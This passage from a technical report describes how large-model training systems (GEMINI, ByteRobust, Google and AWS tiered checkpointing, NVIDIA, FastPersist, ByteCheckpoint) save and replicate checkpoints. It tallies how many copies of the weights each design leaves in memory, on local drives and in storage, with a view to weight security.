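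Training leaves that network idle for short periods while the GPUs compute. GEMINI measures these gaps during the first 20 or so steps, before it starts saving. The gaps vary by less than 10 percent from step to step, so GEMINI can plan which pieces of a shard to send in each gap. It estimates the time to send a piece of size s as α + s/B, where α is a fixed start-up delay and B is the network's bandwidth. It leaves part of every gap unused as a safety margin. Any pieces that don't fit go into the last gap, even if that delays the optimizer. If it does, GEMINI can save less often.

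A shard then travels as follows:

1. The sending GPU cuts its shard into chunks of up to 32 MB.
2. In an idle period, it sends a chunk directly to a GPU on the partner machine. That GPU has reserved 128 MB of memory for the purpose, divided into four buffers of 32 MB.
3. The receiving GPU copies the chunk to its machine's host memory. Meanwhile, the next chunk arrives in another of the four buffers.
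4. The two GPUs repeat this, using the buffers in turn, until the whole shard has arrived.

Each GPU also copies its shard to its own machine's host memory. GEMINI makes this local copy while training traffic occupies the network, so it does not compete with the copying of chunks from other machines.

For the 100-billion-parameter model, each GPU sent 9.4 GB in about 300 chunks. The eight GPUs in one machine together sent 75 GB, which would take 1.5 seconds at the network's full speed. Wang and colleagues report that each save took less than 3 seconds in total.

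The small buffers matter because training leaves only a few hundred megabytes free on each GPU. In a separate test with a 40-billion-parameter model on older V100 GPUs, sending the checkpoint at the start of each step, ignoring the gaps, made steps 10.1 percent longer. Filling each gap with one large piece crashed the run, because the longest gap, 1.6 seconds, needed a buffer of more than 2 GB per GPU. A single 128 MB buffer fitted, but the sender had to wait while the receiver emptied it, which made steps 3.5 percent longer. With four smaller buffers, steps took almost the same time as without checkpointing.

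### How many copies GEMINI keeps

With two replicas, each machine's host memory contains its own shard and its partner's, which makes two full copies across the cluster. GEMINI also keeps two sets of buffers, one for the last finished version and one for the version it is writing, so the cluster can hold up to four full training states. GEMINI does not give this total, but it follows from the paper's description.

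The number of copies reaches four each time a save finishes, when memory holds both the new version and the previous one. The next save overwrites the older version chunk by chunk. Partway through, the buffers contain a mixture of two versions, which can't be used for an exact restart. But one training step changes the weights very little, so a thief could probably still run the mixture as a model.

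In the 2023 test, a full state was about 1.2 TB, so four came to 4.8 TB, or 300 GB of each machine's 1,152 GB of host memory. The complete count was:

| Where | Full copies |
|---|---|
| GPU memory (live state) | 1 |
| Host memory across the 16 machines | up to 4 |
| Remote storage | 1 more every three hours, until someone deletes them |

The replicas that protect a run from failures also reduce the number of machines an intruder would have to break into to collect the full weights. If every machine kept only its own shard, the intruder would need to read the host memory of all 16. With two replicas of each shard, eight machines are enough, one from each pair. In general, with N machines and m replicas of each shard, N/m machines can hold a full copy.

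### What happens after a failure

GEMINI runs a small program called a worker agent on every machine. Each agent reports its machine's health to a shared database. One machine also runs a root agent, which monitors the database, requests replacements for failed machines from the cloud provider, and sends each replacement the location of its shard. If the root agent's machine fails, the other machines elect a new root agent.

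After a software failure, the machines still work and their memory is intact, so each one restarts the training program and loads its shard from its own host memory.

After a hardware failure, the replacement machine takes the failed machine's place and fetches its shard from a surviving partner in under three seconds. The other machines use their own local copies.

If a whole group fails, no copy of its shards remains in memory, and every machine has to load the last checkpoint from remote storage. The machines can't use the surviving shards, because those come from a later step than the remote checkpoint and an exact restart needs every shard from the same step.

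The time lost differs greatly between these cases. One step of the 100-billion-parameter model took 62 seconds, and Wang and colleagues put the average loss at one and a half steps, or 93 seconds, when recovery from memory works. When it doesn't, the formula from the first section gives an average loss of 106 minutes. Checkpoints are saved every three hours, so the latest one is 90 minutes old on average, and saving and loading it over the 20 Gbps link add about eight minutes each.

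Neither figure includes the time needed to get the run going again. Wang and colleagues measured that separately:

| Stage | Software failure | Hardware failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the failure | 15 s | 15 s |
| Serializing the checkpoints in memory | 162 s | 162 s |
| Waiting for a new machine | none | 4–7 min |
| Restarting and warming up | 253 s | 253 s |
| Total | about 7 min | about 12 min |

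Serialization takes so long because GEMINI stores plain tensors and converts them to PyTorch's file format only after a failure, so that PyTorch can load them. Each machine converts both shards it holds. The conversion normally produces new data alongside the old, so a recovery may briefly add up to two more full copies. Standby machines can remove most of the wait for a replacement.

The paper's main claim is that GEMINI recovers more than 13 times faster than a system that saves to remote storage as often as the link allows. That figure covers only lost work and loading time, which total 93 seconds with GEMINI and about 20 minutes with the other system. When detection, serialization and restarting are included, a software failure takes up about 9 minutes with GEMINI and 25 with the other system, a nearly threefold difference. GEMINI also avoids the training pauses needed to serialize each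 checkpoint, which took up 14.5 percent of the other system's time.

In a simulation with 1,000 machines and 15 failures a day, GEMINI spent about 91 percent of the time on useful training. By the figures above, more than four fifths of the lost time went to detecting failures, serializing checkpoints and restarting, so saving even more often would have gained very little.

The comparison also depends on the slow remote storage in this test, where a save took eight minutes. Lablup saved about the same amount of data in 18 seconds, so peer memory's lead over good shared storage is now much smaller than it was in this test.

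### ByteDance's choice of partners

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, which had managed the company's training clusters for more than a year. At every step, it saves a checkpoint to the machine's own host memory and to a partner machine's, much as GEMINI does. It also uses local solid-state drives. ByteRobust avoids remote storage partly because remote storage had been unreliable. Over three months, errors in ByteDance's distributed file system caused 1,104 incidents in its training jobs.

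ByteRobust chooses backup partners differently because of how it handles faults. When a job hangs, finding the faulty machines can take hours, so ByteRobust removes every machine in the suspect parallel group, such as all eight machines of one pipeline, even though usually only one or two are faulty. If those machines held each other's backups, removing them would destroy every copy of some shards.

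ByteRobust has each GPU send its backup to a partner that shares none of its pipeline, tensor or data-parallel groups. In the paper's example of 16 GPUs, GPUs 8 and 9 exchange backups with GPUs 2 and 3. A run that uses only one kind of parallelism, such as ZeRO alone, has no such partner, so ByteRobust uses neighbouring machines instead. GEMINI's formula doesn't account for machines in the same parallel group being lost together, because it treats every set of failed machines as equally likely.

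ByteRobust sends backups in small pieces during the forward and backward passes. The optimizer waits only for each GPU's local copy to finish, and the transfer to the partner can continue during the update. In tests with a checkpoint at every step, training kept at least 99 percent of its normal speed.

Wan and colleagues also tested a GEMINI-style method in the same setting. With a 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs, it paused training for 1.84 seconds per step and cut training speed to 70 percent of normal. With a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs, the pause was 0.18 seconds and the speed was 97 percent of normal. The smaller model's figures imply steps of only about 4.5 seconds, against 62 in GEMINI's own test, which left far less time to send copies without delaying training. ByteDance may also have tuned its own method more carefully than the GEMINI-style one. Still, the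 results suggest that GEMINI showed no overhead in its own test partly because the steps were slow.

A three-month production run on 9,600 GPUs using ByteRobust spent up to 97 percent of its time on productive training. Faster fault detection and standby machines probably explain much of that result, and the paper does not report the checkpoints' contribution separately.

ByteRobust also alternates between two buffers in host memory. Two versions on each GPU's own machine and at least one backup with its partner would make three full copies in memory, or four if the backups have two buffers as well. The copies on the local drives are additional and, unlike those in memory, survive a loss of power.

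### Recovery from a working replica

A run with several data-parallel replicas, unlike GEMINI's test run, already has spare copies of the weights in GPU memory. Google and Meta have both described ways to recover using these copies.

*Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (Gemini Team, 2023) reports that periodic saves to storage could not keep training efficient enough at the scale of Google's first Gemini models. Google instead kept redundant copies of the model state in memory and recovered directly from an intact copy after an unexpected hardware failure. For the largest job, goodput, the share of elapsed time spent computing useful new steps, rose from 85 to 97 percent, so the share of time lost fell from 15 to 3 percent. Google attributes the gain to faster recovery, though it also used standby hardware and new methods for finding faulty chips.

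The report does not state how many copies Google kept or where. The redundant copies could be the replicas that were training on different data, in which case the method added no copies. Google could also have kept extra copies in host memory, as GEMINI does. The phrase "intact model replica" slightly supports the first reading.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Google kept a training run going after a failure without waiting for replacement machines. The run used several pods, each with 8,960 of Google's TPU chips, in more than one data centre, and hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour. After a local failure, the system dropped the affected slice of chips and continued with the others, which still had the training state in their own memory. This took tens of seconds, compared with at least 10 minutes to wait for healthy machines, and training ran at about 97 percent of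 full speed until the slice returned.

During the Gemini 2.5 run, the chips were computing 93.4 percent of the time. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, compare this with 97 percent for the first Gemini models and note that the earlier run was smaller. The two figures also measure different things. About 4.5 percent of the steps computed for Gemini 2.5 were replays or rollbacks, so the share of time spent on new steps was closer to 89 percent.

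Meta's method is the most fully described. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, divide a run into 10 to 20 replicas of thousands of GPUs each. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops. Suppose the others are about to start step 100 when that replica is ready to return:

1. The healthy replicas begin step 100 as usual.
2. Meanwhile, the returning replica fetches the state as it stood after step 99. The healthy GPUs copy that state to their host memory, and the returning GPUs download it from there over HTTP, which keeps the transfer off the fast network that training uses.
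3. At the end of the step, the healthy replicas contribute their gradients and the returning one contributes zeros.
4. Every replica applies the same combined update, and all of them start step 101 with identical weights.

As with the background copying in the previous section, this works because the weights do not change until the optimizer runs. If the download takes longer than a step, which averages about 20 seconds, the healthy replicas must wait.

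Meta estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. If each failure stops the whole run for 10 minutes, only 44 percent of the time is left for training. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, the new method reduced the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share of effective training time to 80 percent. One replica also writes the model and optimizer state to remote storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, in case the whole system has to restart.

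Each recovery of a failed replica creates a backup in host memory, spread over machines in the healthy replicas, but this approach does not need a permanent one there. At one failure every 18 minutes, this would happen about 80 times a day. GPU memory holds 10 to 20 full sets of weights throughout the run, so most of the copies come from having many replicas.

Google has since tested a looser arrangement on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues let groups of chips, called learners, train separate versions of the model and merge them a piece at a time. A learner that returns after a long failure gets up-to-date state from another learner. In simulations of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight learners had 88 percent goodput, compared with 58 percent for a conventional run that could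 drop failed slices.

Merging the learners' weights requires further copies. After every step, each learner copies its model to the host memory of its own machines so that it can send pieces without interrupting training. A separate group of machines without accelerators holds the merged weights. With eight learners, there are at least 17 full copies of the weights: eight in accelerator memory, eight in host memory and one merged copy. The learners' copies differ slightly because each learner trains on different data, but any of them could be run as a model.

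## How do cloud services and local drives link memory to a storage bucket?

ByteDance and Meta built their recovery systems for their own clusters. Companies that rent machines can now get peer replication as a cloud service from Google or Amazon, or as an open-source library from NVIDIA. With the cloud services, a single save supplies the copies in memory and, periodically, a copy in a storage bucket, whereas GEMINI saved to memory and remote storage separately.

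Google's service writes to a RAM disk, a part of host memory that the operating system presents as an ordinary drive. Programs can save files there at close to the speed of memory. Unlike a buffer that belongs to the training process, these files remain when that process crashes or ends, but they are lost if the power fails.

### Google's Multi-Tier Checkpointing

Google introduced Multi-Tier Checkpointing in 2025 for jobs on more than 1,000 machines. It runs on Google Kubernetes Engine, a service that starts and restarts programs across a cluster. Messer and Kakurin (2025), in *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing*, report that customers could previously save only every 30 minutes, and that a restarted job waited up to 30 minutes to read the last checkpoint back. With the new service, a save goes like this:

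1. The training job on each machine writes its shard to that machine's RAM disk, in a folder named after the training step. The job does nothing else and has no contact with the other tiers.
2. A program called the Replicator, which runs on every machine, detects the new folder and copies it to the RAM disks of one or more peers.
3. At longer intervals, the Replicator uploads one of the saved versions to Cloud Storage, Google's bucket service. The user guide, Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing*, recommends at least 30 minutes between these backups.
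4. Once every machine has saved a newer version, the Replicator deletes the older ones from the RAM disks. It keeps any version that it is still uploading until the upload ends.

The Replicator uploads checkpoint files that are already in host memory, on the RAM disk, so a backup doesn't require an extra pause in training. In an earlier Google method, the job itself sent checkpoints to the bucket, and training had to stop while the job copied the state out of the accelerators for the upload.

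#### Which machines hold which shards

At startup, the job writes a small configuration file containing the machine's number, the number of machines and the backup interval. The file can also list the machine's peers or specify only how many it should have, in which case the Replicator chooses them.

The Replicator uses the network layout to look for two kinds of peer. A near peer has a fast connection but is more likely to fail at the same time, because it may be in the same block of machines. A far peer is slower to reach but safer. With GEMINI, the operator had to avoid such joint failures. In the example in Google's guide, machine 0 in a cluster of 32 has machines 1 and 16 as peers, apparently one of each kind.

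If all 32 machines in that example saved different shards, each would hold its own shard and two from other machines. The cluster would have three full copies of every version, and an intruder might need to read only 11 machines to collect all the weights.

Runs with data-parallel replicas usually avoid this. Two machines in different replicas save identical shards, so the Replicator pairs them as peers and checks that their data match, without sending checkpoint data between them or using extra space. If someone configures the peers wrongly, it falls back to ordinary copying.

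For the largest models, a RAM disk may have no room for a peer's shard. The job can then set the Replicator to treat replicas as identical. Dedicated machines can also do the uploads instead of the machines that store the latest checkpoint, so some shards may pass through machines that would not otherwise hold them.

MaxText's *Multi-tier checkpointing*, the documentation for Google's open-source training program, gives an example that shows how many copies remain after this deduplication. A model with 70 billion parameters trains on slices of 32 machines, where a slice is a group of TPU chips joined by their own fast network. The checkpoint is 840 GB, so each machine saves about 26 GB. If there are two slices, the minimum MaxText requires, and each trains one replica, the 64 machines hold two full copies of the latest version, and up to four during a save. Ten such slices would hold 10 copies,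 and up to 20 during a save.

These copies add less risk than one might expect from their number, because each machine's RAM disk holds only the shard already in that machine's accelerators. An intruder still has to read 32 machines to collect every shard. Copying shards to other machines, as GEMINI does, reduces the number of machines an intruder has to read.

#### How much memory the RAM disks need

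Google Cloud tells customers to make each RAM disk 2.2 times the size of the local checkpoint on TPUs, and 6.6 times on GPUs with one peer. The guide doesn't explain these figures, but the TPU figure can be reconstructed from MaxText's rule of twice the shard size plus a margin of 10 to 15 percent, or 60 GB per machine in the example above. A 10 percent margin gives 2.2. Each machine needs room for two versions because it has to keep the old one until the new one is complete everywhere. TPUs need no extra room for peer copies because the slices already hold identical data.

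The GPU figure would follow if each machine kept three versions of its own shard and its peer's, with the same margin (2 × 3 × 1.1 = 6.6). The third version could be one that the Replicator is still uploading while the job finishes one save and begins the next. This is only an inference, and it is weakened by the fact that TPU jobs also upload backups but have room for only two versions. Two versions of three shards (a machine's own, a near peer's and a far peer's) would also give 6.6, but that fits badly with the guide, which specifies a single peer.

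Either way, each machine has room for six shards. If the machines' own shards add up to one full copy, the RAM disks could together hold six full copies. They would usually hold fewer, because the Replicator deletes old versions soon after each save.

#### When copies disappear

A version normally stays on the RAM disks for about one save interval, which is ten steps in MaxText's example. The last version of a run remains after the job ends because, according to MaxText, the RAM disk outlives the job's containers (the packages in which Kubernetes runs programs). When another job starts, the Replicator deletes stale and temporary files. An administrator can also remove the RAM disks altogether by deleting the service's configuration from the cluster.

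The service writes backups to the bucket and never changes or deletes them, and Google Cloud says that customers are responsible for setting a retention policy. Without one, a 90-day run with a backup every 30 minutes would leave 4,320 full copies, which would take up 3.6 petabytes for the 70-billion-parameter model. The storage bill would probably prompt someone to act before any security review did.

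The guide suggests an open-source clean-up tool and shows a command that keeps 24 hourly, 7 daily and 5 weekly backups, plus every monthly and yearly one. After 90 days, this would leave about 40 full copies, a few of them kept permanently. As printed, however, the command only lists the backups it would delete, and the user has to add another option to delete them.

If a run has gone wrong and its latest checkpoints are suspect, an operator can make the job restart from an older backup by placing a file naming that version in the backup folder.

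#### Restarting, and how much time it saves

After an ordinary failure, the Replicator searches the RAM disks and the bucket for the newest complete version. It puts each machine's shard on that machine's RAM disk, copying it from a peer if one has it and from the bucket otherwise. The job reads the shard from the RAM disk in either case. A replacement machine can take over any position in the run, and the Replicator puts the shard for that position on its RAM disk.

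Google reports a 6.59 percent gain in goodput on a job with about 35,000 TPU v5p chips. Messer and Kakurin don't describe the system it replaced or how often the job failed, but their other numbers allow a rough check. A job that saves every 30 minutes loses an average of 15 minutes of work when it fails, and up to 30 more minutes loading the checkpoint. If the new service saves every five minutes and loads in one, it loses about three and a half minutes. The difference is roughly 40 minutes per failure, or 6.59 percent of the time if the job failed about every ten hours. Messer and Kakurin say that clusters with tens of thousands of accelerators fail every few hours, and at that rate the gain should have been two or three times larger. The older system was probably faster than their worst case, or the job was more reliable than most.

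#### ML Flashpoint

Google also publishes a library called ML Flashpoint, which keeps recovery copies in memory and leaves writing to the bucket to other software. According to Google's *Overview* of the library, each machine first creates a marker file that labels the new checkpoint as unfinished. Training stops during staging. The library then writes the shard to a RAM disk and sends it to one or more peers in the background. When all ranks have finished, it removes the marker and deletes earlier versions.

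With one peer, this leaves two full copies between saves and up to four during a save, if the ranks do not save duplicate data. Google's *ML Flashpoint* page suggests that users can then save to long-term storage less often. This would leave fewer copies in the bucket, where they last longest.

### Amazon's managed tiered checkpointing

Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched a similar service in September 2025 for HyperPod, its managed training clusters. According to AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing*, once a customer turns the service on, a program on the cluster reserves part of the machines' host memory and manages it as a shared store for checkpoints. The service copies each machine's data to "adjacent" machines and periodically saves a checkpoint to S3, Amazon's bucket storage.

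AWS says its copies protect against the failure of one or several machines, but it doesn't specify how many copies it makes or which machines count as adjacent. If adjacent machines are physically close, they could fail together. Google's far peers are meant to protect against this.

#### Memory and save frequency

According to AWS's *Set up managed tiered checkpointing*, the customer can give the service between 20 and 100 percent of host memory. GEMINI's test machines, which were also Amazon's, each had 1,152 GB of host memory and a 75 GB shard. If each machine also held a replica of another machine's shard, one version would take 150 GB per machine. An allocation of 20 percent, or 230 GB, would hold one such version but not two, so there would be no room to finish a new one before deleting the old. Two versions would need 26 percent. Half the memory would hold three versions, or six full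 copies across the cluster. AWS's description doesn't show whether the service fills the memory it is given.

The library that connects the training program to the service plugs into PyTorch's asynchronous save. PyTorch therefore stages a copy in host memory first. Host memory then probably gains a second copy in the shared store, plus its replicas, before PyTorch releases the staged copy.

Every save goes to memory, and the training program sets a flag to copy a save to S3 as well. AWS's sample program saves to memory every 10 steps and to S3 every 50. With GEMINI's 62-second steps, that would mean a save to memory about every 10 minutes and one to S3 about every 52. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Checkpointing Library* suggests less frequent S3 saves for bigger models, and only every 200 steps when the weights exceed 10 GB. A 7-billion-parameter model exceeds that, with 14 GB of weights in 16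 bits. For GEMINI's model, 200 steps would take nearly three and a half hours, close to the three-hour interval of its remote saves.

When a job restarts, the library tries memory first and reads from S3 if that fails.

#### Retention

It is harder to tell how long the copies are kept. AWS's *Announcing Managed Tiered Checkpointing for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025) says customers can set retention policies for both memory and persistent storage, and the library's documentation also says that retention in memory is configurable. But none of the five settings the library lists controls how many versions to keep. They are the job's name, the number of processes, the S3 location, the flag for S3 saves and a logging option.

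The documentation's example of loading an older checkpoint does not show whether memory holds more than the latest version. The example loads step 500, which the sample program would also have saved to S3, so it would work either way.

Over its 1,000 steps, the sample program makes 100 saves in memory and 20 in S3, and it contains no code to delete any of them. The service presumably clears the ones in memory, since memory would otherwise fill up. The 20 in S3 would stay until the customer deleted them or set an expiry rule on the bucket. Google customers who want fewer copies in their bucket have to do much the same.

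### What local drives add

Many training machines also contain solid-state drives. The fast ones connect through NVMe, an interface designed for such drives, and can replace a RAM disk. Files on a drive survive a restart or a power cut. Drives also usually have more room than memory, and using them frees host memory for other work, such as preparing training data.

Writing to local drives is slower than copying to host memory, though. The eight NVMe drives in an NVIDIA DGX-2 can together write 24.8 GB per second, about a quarter of the rate at which the Polaris machines in Maurya and colleagues' tests could copy from four GPUs to host memory. A 75 GB shard like GEMINI's would take about three seconds at the drives' full speed. Ordinary software reaches only a fraction of that speed, as the FastPersist tests below show.

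A drive in a failed machine is also inaccessible, so checkpoints on local drives still need copies on other machines or in a bucket. Supercomputer centres used this approach before anyone trained large language models. *Checkpoint file system research*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a library called SCR. Programs write their checkpoints to a drive or RAM disk on each machine, SCR adds redundancy across machines, and only some of the checkpoints go on to the shared file system. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* includes a simpler version for AI training, in which the job saves to fast local storage and then uploads to a bucket.

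### NVIDIA's local checkpoints

NVIDIA's Resiliency Extension, a library for PyTorch, can save checkpoints to local solid-state drives or RAM disks, according to its *Local Checkpointing* page. It can also replicate them to other machines. The library does not upload these checkpoints to a bucket, so the training program has to make its own long-term saves.

Each rank writes its shard to a file with "dirty" in its name and renames the file when it is complete. After the whole checkpoint succeeds, each rank deletes its files from earlier steps. If a save fails, the rank deletes the files from that attempt.

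#### Choosing the partners

For replication, the library puts ranks into groups called cliques, which work like GEMINI's groups. In NVIDIA's *Usage guide*, the replication factor is the size of a clique, and the replication jump is the gap between consecutive ranks in it. The user sets both. For example, four machines with eight GPUs each might have ranks 0 to 7 on the first machine, 8 to 15 on the second, and so on. With a factor of 2 and a jump of 8, rank 0 exchanges shards with rank 8, rank 1 with rank 9, and so on, so the first and second machines back each other up, as do the third and fourth.

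A jump of 1 would pair rank 0 with rank 1, on the same machine. The run would store every shard twice and still lose both copies if that machine failed. The SameMachineReplicationException error in NVIDIA's library may not catch this mistake. The source code (NVIDIA, 2024) raises the error only when a file with the same name already exists, and each rank writes to its own folder, so two ranks on one machine would not trigger it.

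If the user turns replication off when loading a checkpoint on restart, the library ignores the replicas and may fail to recover it, even though all its pieces still exist.

#### Counting the copies

NVIDIA tells users to provide space for two files per rank, one clean and one dirty, multiplied by the replication factor. With a factor of 2, a cluster whose ranks together save one full copy would hold two full copies between saves and up to four at the end of a save. GEMINI reaches the same maximum, but NVIDIA's library deletes the previous version as soon as the new one is complete.

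The number of copies also depends on whether each data-parallel replica saves everything. Megatron Bridge, NVIDIA's software for training with its Megatron library, has a setting for local checkpoints called "fully parallel". *Orbax* (Gaffney, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategy of almost the same name in NVIDIA's NeMo software that divides the saving among the replicas. If the local setting works the same way, adding replicas to a run adds no copies on the drives, unlike in Google's TPU design.

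The clean-up step can leave old checkpoints on the drives in two ways. It runs only after a later save succeeds, so a job's last checkpoint stays there. It also searches only the folder for the current rank and session (a label that distinguishes one job from another), so old shards remain if a machine gets different rank numbers after a restart or a new job uses another label. Megatron Bridge calls these checkpoints "non-persistent", which is misleading when they are on a solid-state drive, because they remain after the machine is switched off.

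### FastPersist and the speed of local drives

*FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft paper, found that PyTorch's standard save function left most of the local drives' speed unused. The tests ran on eight DGX-2 machines with a total of 128 V100 GPUs. When a single GPU saved a 10 GB checkpoint, it used about 3 percent of the drives' speed, so the save took roughly 13 seconds. Even with more GPUs writing at once, none of the five models tested reached 20 percent.

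One of FastPersist's three changes is to write files using newer Linux functions and two pinned buffers, so that the GPU can fill one buffer while the drive empties the other. This alone made writing from one GPU up to 6.6 times faster. Because the buffers are small (2 to 128 MB in the tests), host memory holds only a fraction of the checkpoint at any moment.

The second change divides the writing among data-parallel replicas. Usually only one replica writes the checkpoint, and the drives on the other replicas' machines sit idle. FastPersist gives each replica an equal number of bytes to write and fixes the division before training starts, so the ranks do not need to exchange messages during a save. Using fewer GPUs can be faster. On eight machines, FastPersist wrote a 10 GB checkpoint fastest with two GPUs per machine, because with more, the pieces became too small and the GPUs competed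 for the same drives.

FastPersist writes the checkpoint during the next step's forward and backward passes, and the optimizer waits until the data is on the drives. The systems in the second section wait only for the copy to host memory, so a crash can destroy that copy after training has resumed but before it reaches storage. FastPersist prevents this, but the wait is longer if the drives are slow.

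On all 128 GPUs, saving a checkpoint was 116 times faster than with the standard method for a model with 0.7 billion parameters and 28 times faster for one with 13 billion. The larger model gained less because the cluster could hold only eight replicas of it, compared with 128 of the smaller model, so fewer replicas shared the writing. At the peak rate of 146 GB per second, writing the larger model's 173 GB checkpoint to the drives took about 1.2 seconds. Saving at every step slowed training by less than 5 percent.

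The GPUs are old, the models are small, and few large runs would still use the baseline method. The lasting result is that local drives were fast enough to save a checkpoint at every step and that the software was the bottleneck.

Dividing the writing also changes where the weights are stored. The smallest model fits on one GPU, so with the standard method one machine's drives hold a full copy. With FastPersist, that copy can be spread over all eight machines. An intruder would then have to read all eight to get the full weights, but losing any one machine makes the checkpoint unusable, because FastPersist does not replicate the pieces. To keep the checkpoint usable after such a loss, an operator has to add peer copies or uploads, which weakens the protection against intruders.

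FastPersist changes only how PyTorch writes the files, and deletion is still left to the training program. Each of the eight machines stores about 22 GB of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoint, so each terabyte of drive space per machine holds 46 versions, which is only 46 steps of training when every step is saved.

Google has since applied the same division to saves that go straight to a bucket. In Orbax, its checkpointing library for the JAX framework, each replica can copy and write an equal part of every array. Gaffney and colleagues simulated this for a 70-billion-parameter model on ordinary cloud machines without accelerators, with 64 machines per replica. With 16 replicas, the average save took 33 seconds, compared with 78 when one replica did all the writing. With 32 replicas, the times were 77 and 132 seconds. The shared save was slower than with 16 replicas because the pieces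 were so small that the bucket had to handle a very large number of requests. Host memory holds one staged copy of the model whether one replica writes or all of them do. When 16 replicas share the work, that copy is spread over 1,024 machines instead of 64.

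## How do checkpoints reach remote storage, and where do they go next?

The cloud services upload a checkpoint to a bucket and leave it there. In a company that develops many models, other jobs soon read the checkpoint, often on different machines and with a different number of GPUs. ByteDance built ByteCheckpoint to handle both the upload and these later reads. It runs on a platform with tens of thousands of GPUs that train text, image and video models. The ByteCheckpoint paper (Wan et al.) is also one of the few sources that report how often later jobs load a checkpoint.

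ByteCheckpoint extends PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint and works with several training libraries, including NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. It mainly saves to HDFS, the Hadoop Distributed File System. According to Apache Hadoop's *HDFS Architecture*, HDFS splits each file into blocks, typically 128 MB each, and spreads them over many storage servers, called DataNodes. A separate server, the NameNode, records which blocks make up each file. ByteDance rewrote HDFS in C++ and reports a capacity of hundreds of petabytes and a total speed of 10 TB per second.

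### One save, from GPU to HDFS

Each rank writes one file for its share of the weights, one for its share of the optimizer state and one for small items such as the random-number state. A few ranks also write the data loader's state. A save goes like this:

1. **Planning.** The ranks agree on who writes what. For a model with 405 billion parameters on 8,960 GPUs, this took 62 seconds. ByteCheckpoint keeps the plan and reuses it for every later save in the same session.
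2. **Staging.** Each GPU copies its data to pinned host memory. ByteCheckpoint uses two pinned buffers in turn, so that the GPU can fill one while the CPU empties the other.
3. **Serialization.** Several processes serialize the data and write the resulting files to shared memory, which is also part of host memory.
4. **Upload.** Uploading starts as soon as a file is ready. HDFS only lets a program add data to the end of a file, so several threads can't write different parts of one file at once. ByteCheckpoint therefore cuts the file into sub-files of a fixed size and uploads them in parallel.
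5. **Joining.** The NameNode merges the sub-files into one file by changing its list of blocks. The data itself does not move.
6. **Integrity check.** The ranks confirm that they have all finished, because one missing file can make the whole checkpoint unusable.

Once the plan exists, training pauses for little more than staging. In a run of a 70-billion-parameter model on 2,400 GPUs, one rank took 0.08 seconds to stage its share of the weights, 1.9 to serialize it, 0.5 to write it to shared memory and 6.7 to upload it.

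Several of these steps are designed to avoid training pauses that simpler versions caused at scale. The usual integrity check made every rank wait for all the others, which stopped training for about 20 seconds per save on about 10,000 GPUs. ByteCheckpoint instead collects the ranks' confirmations in the background through a tree of machines. Collecting the data loader's state could stop training for another 8 seconds, so the loader now prepares it during the step before a save.

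Parallel upload raised the speed for a single file from under 100 MB per second with an ordinary HDFS client to as much as 3 GB per second. But it gave the NameNode far more work. A run on 8,960 GPUs writes about 27,000 files per checkpoint, each in several pieces, and the NameNode at first joined them one at a time. ByteDance made it join many at once and removed redundant checks, which cut the longest delay per file from 3 seconds to 0.15.

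During a save, host memory can hold the same data both in a pinned buffer and as a file in shared memory. How much stays there afterwards depends on details that Wan and colleagues do not give. If each of the two pinned buffers has room for a rank's whole share, together they could keep the last two versions between saves. Smaller buffers would keep only fragments. The files in shared memory would add another copy unless the software deletes them after the upload.

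### Which machines save the weights

The 405B run had 70 data-parallel replicas of the model, each spread over 128 GPUs, and had to save the weights of only one. In the versions ByteDance compared, PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint and Megatron's checkpointing software gave this work to the first data-parallel group, in effect the first replica. Each of its 128 GPUs would have to save 6.3 GB of 16-bit weights, while the other 8,832 GPUs would save none.

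ByteCheckpoint divides the work among all the replicas. During planning, the coordinator assigns each tensor shard in turn to whichever of the ranks holding it has the least to save so far. The average falls to about 90 MB of weights per GPU, though the division is not perfectly even because the coordinator assigns whole shards. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, this balancing cut save time from 34.7 to 20.3 seconds.

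Balanced saving also changes where the weights appear in host memory. With eight GPUs per machine, the older method stages a full set of 16-bit weights on 16 machines, while balanced saving spreads it over as many as 1,120. As with FastPersist, an intruder who could read only the saved copy would have to break into many more machines to get the full set. An intruder who could read GPU memory would gain nothing from either method, because any one replica's 16 machines already hold all the weights in GPU memory. If the run uses ZeRO, the 32-bit weights in the optimizer state are already divided among the replicas, and each rank saves its own part under both methods.

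ByteCheckpoint apparently plans before it stages the weights, since Wan and colleagues count the first planning round as a pause in training. Each rank can then copy only what it has to save, so host memory receives one set of weights in total, unlike in an ordinary PyTorch save.

PyTorch now divides the work in a similar way, as do FastPersist, Orbax and NVIDIA's NeMo. By default, PyTorch's code (Meta's *_dedup_save_plans.py*) assigns a duplicated tensor to the rank with the smallest save plan.

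### Loading into a different layout

Suppose each of eight GPUs saves three rows of a 24-row weight matrix to its own file, and the run then restarts on six GPUs, which need four rows each. The first GPU now needs all of the first file and one row of the second, and the second GPU needs the other two rows of the second file and two rows of the third. Engineers call this rearrangement resharding.

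ByteCheckpoint can do it during loading because its files do not depend on the layout that produced them. For each tensor shard, it records the tensor's name, where the shard begins along each dimension and how far it extends. A global metadata file links every such entry to a file and a position in that file. When a job loads the checkpoint:

1. Every rank reads the global metadata file.
2. Each rank compares the parts of each tensor that it needs with the parts in storage, and lists the pieces to read.
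3. The coordinator collects the lists and removes duplicates. If several replicas need the same piece, only one rank reads it.
4. The ranks download the files into shared memory, copy the tensors to their GPUs and send pieces to the other replicas over the fast links between GPUs.

Loading therefore puts weights into the host memory of the receiving machines as well as their GPU memory, at least for a time.

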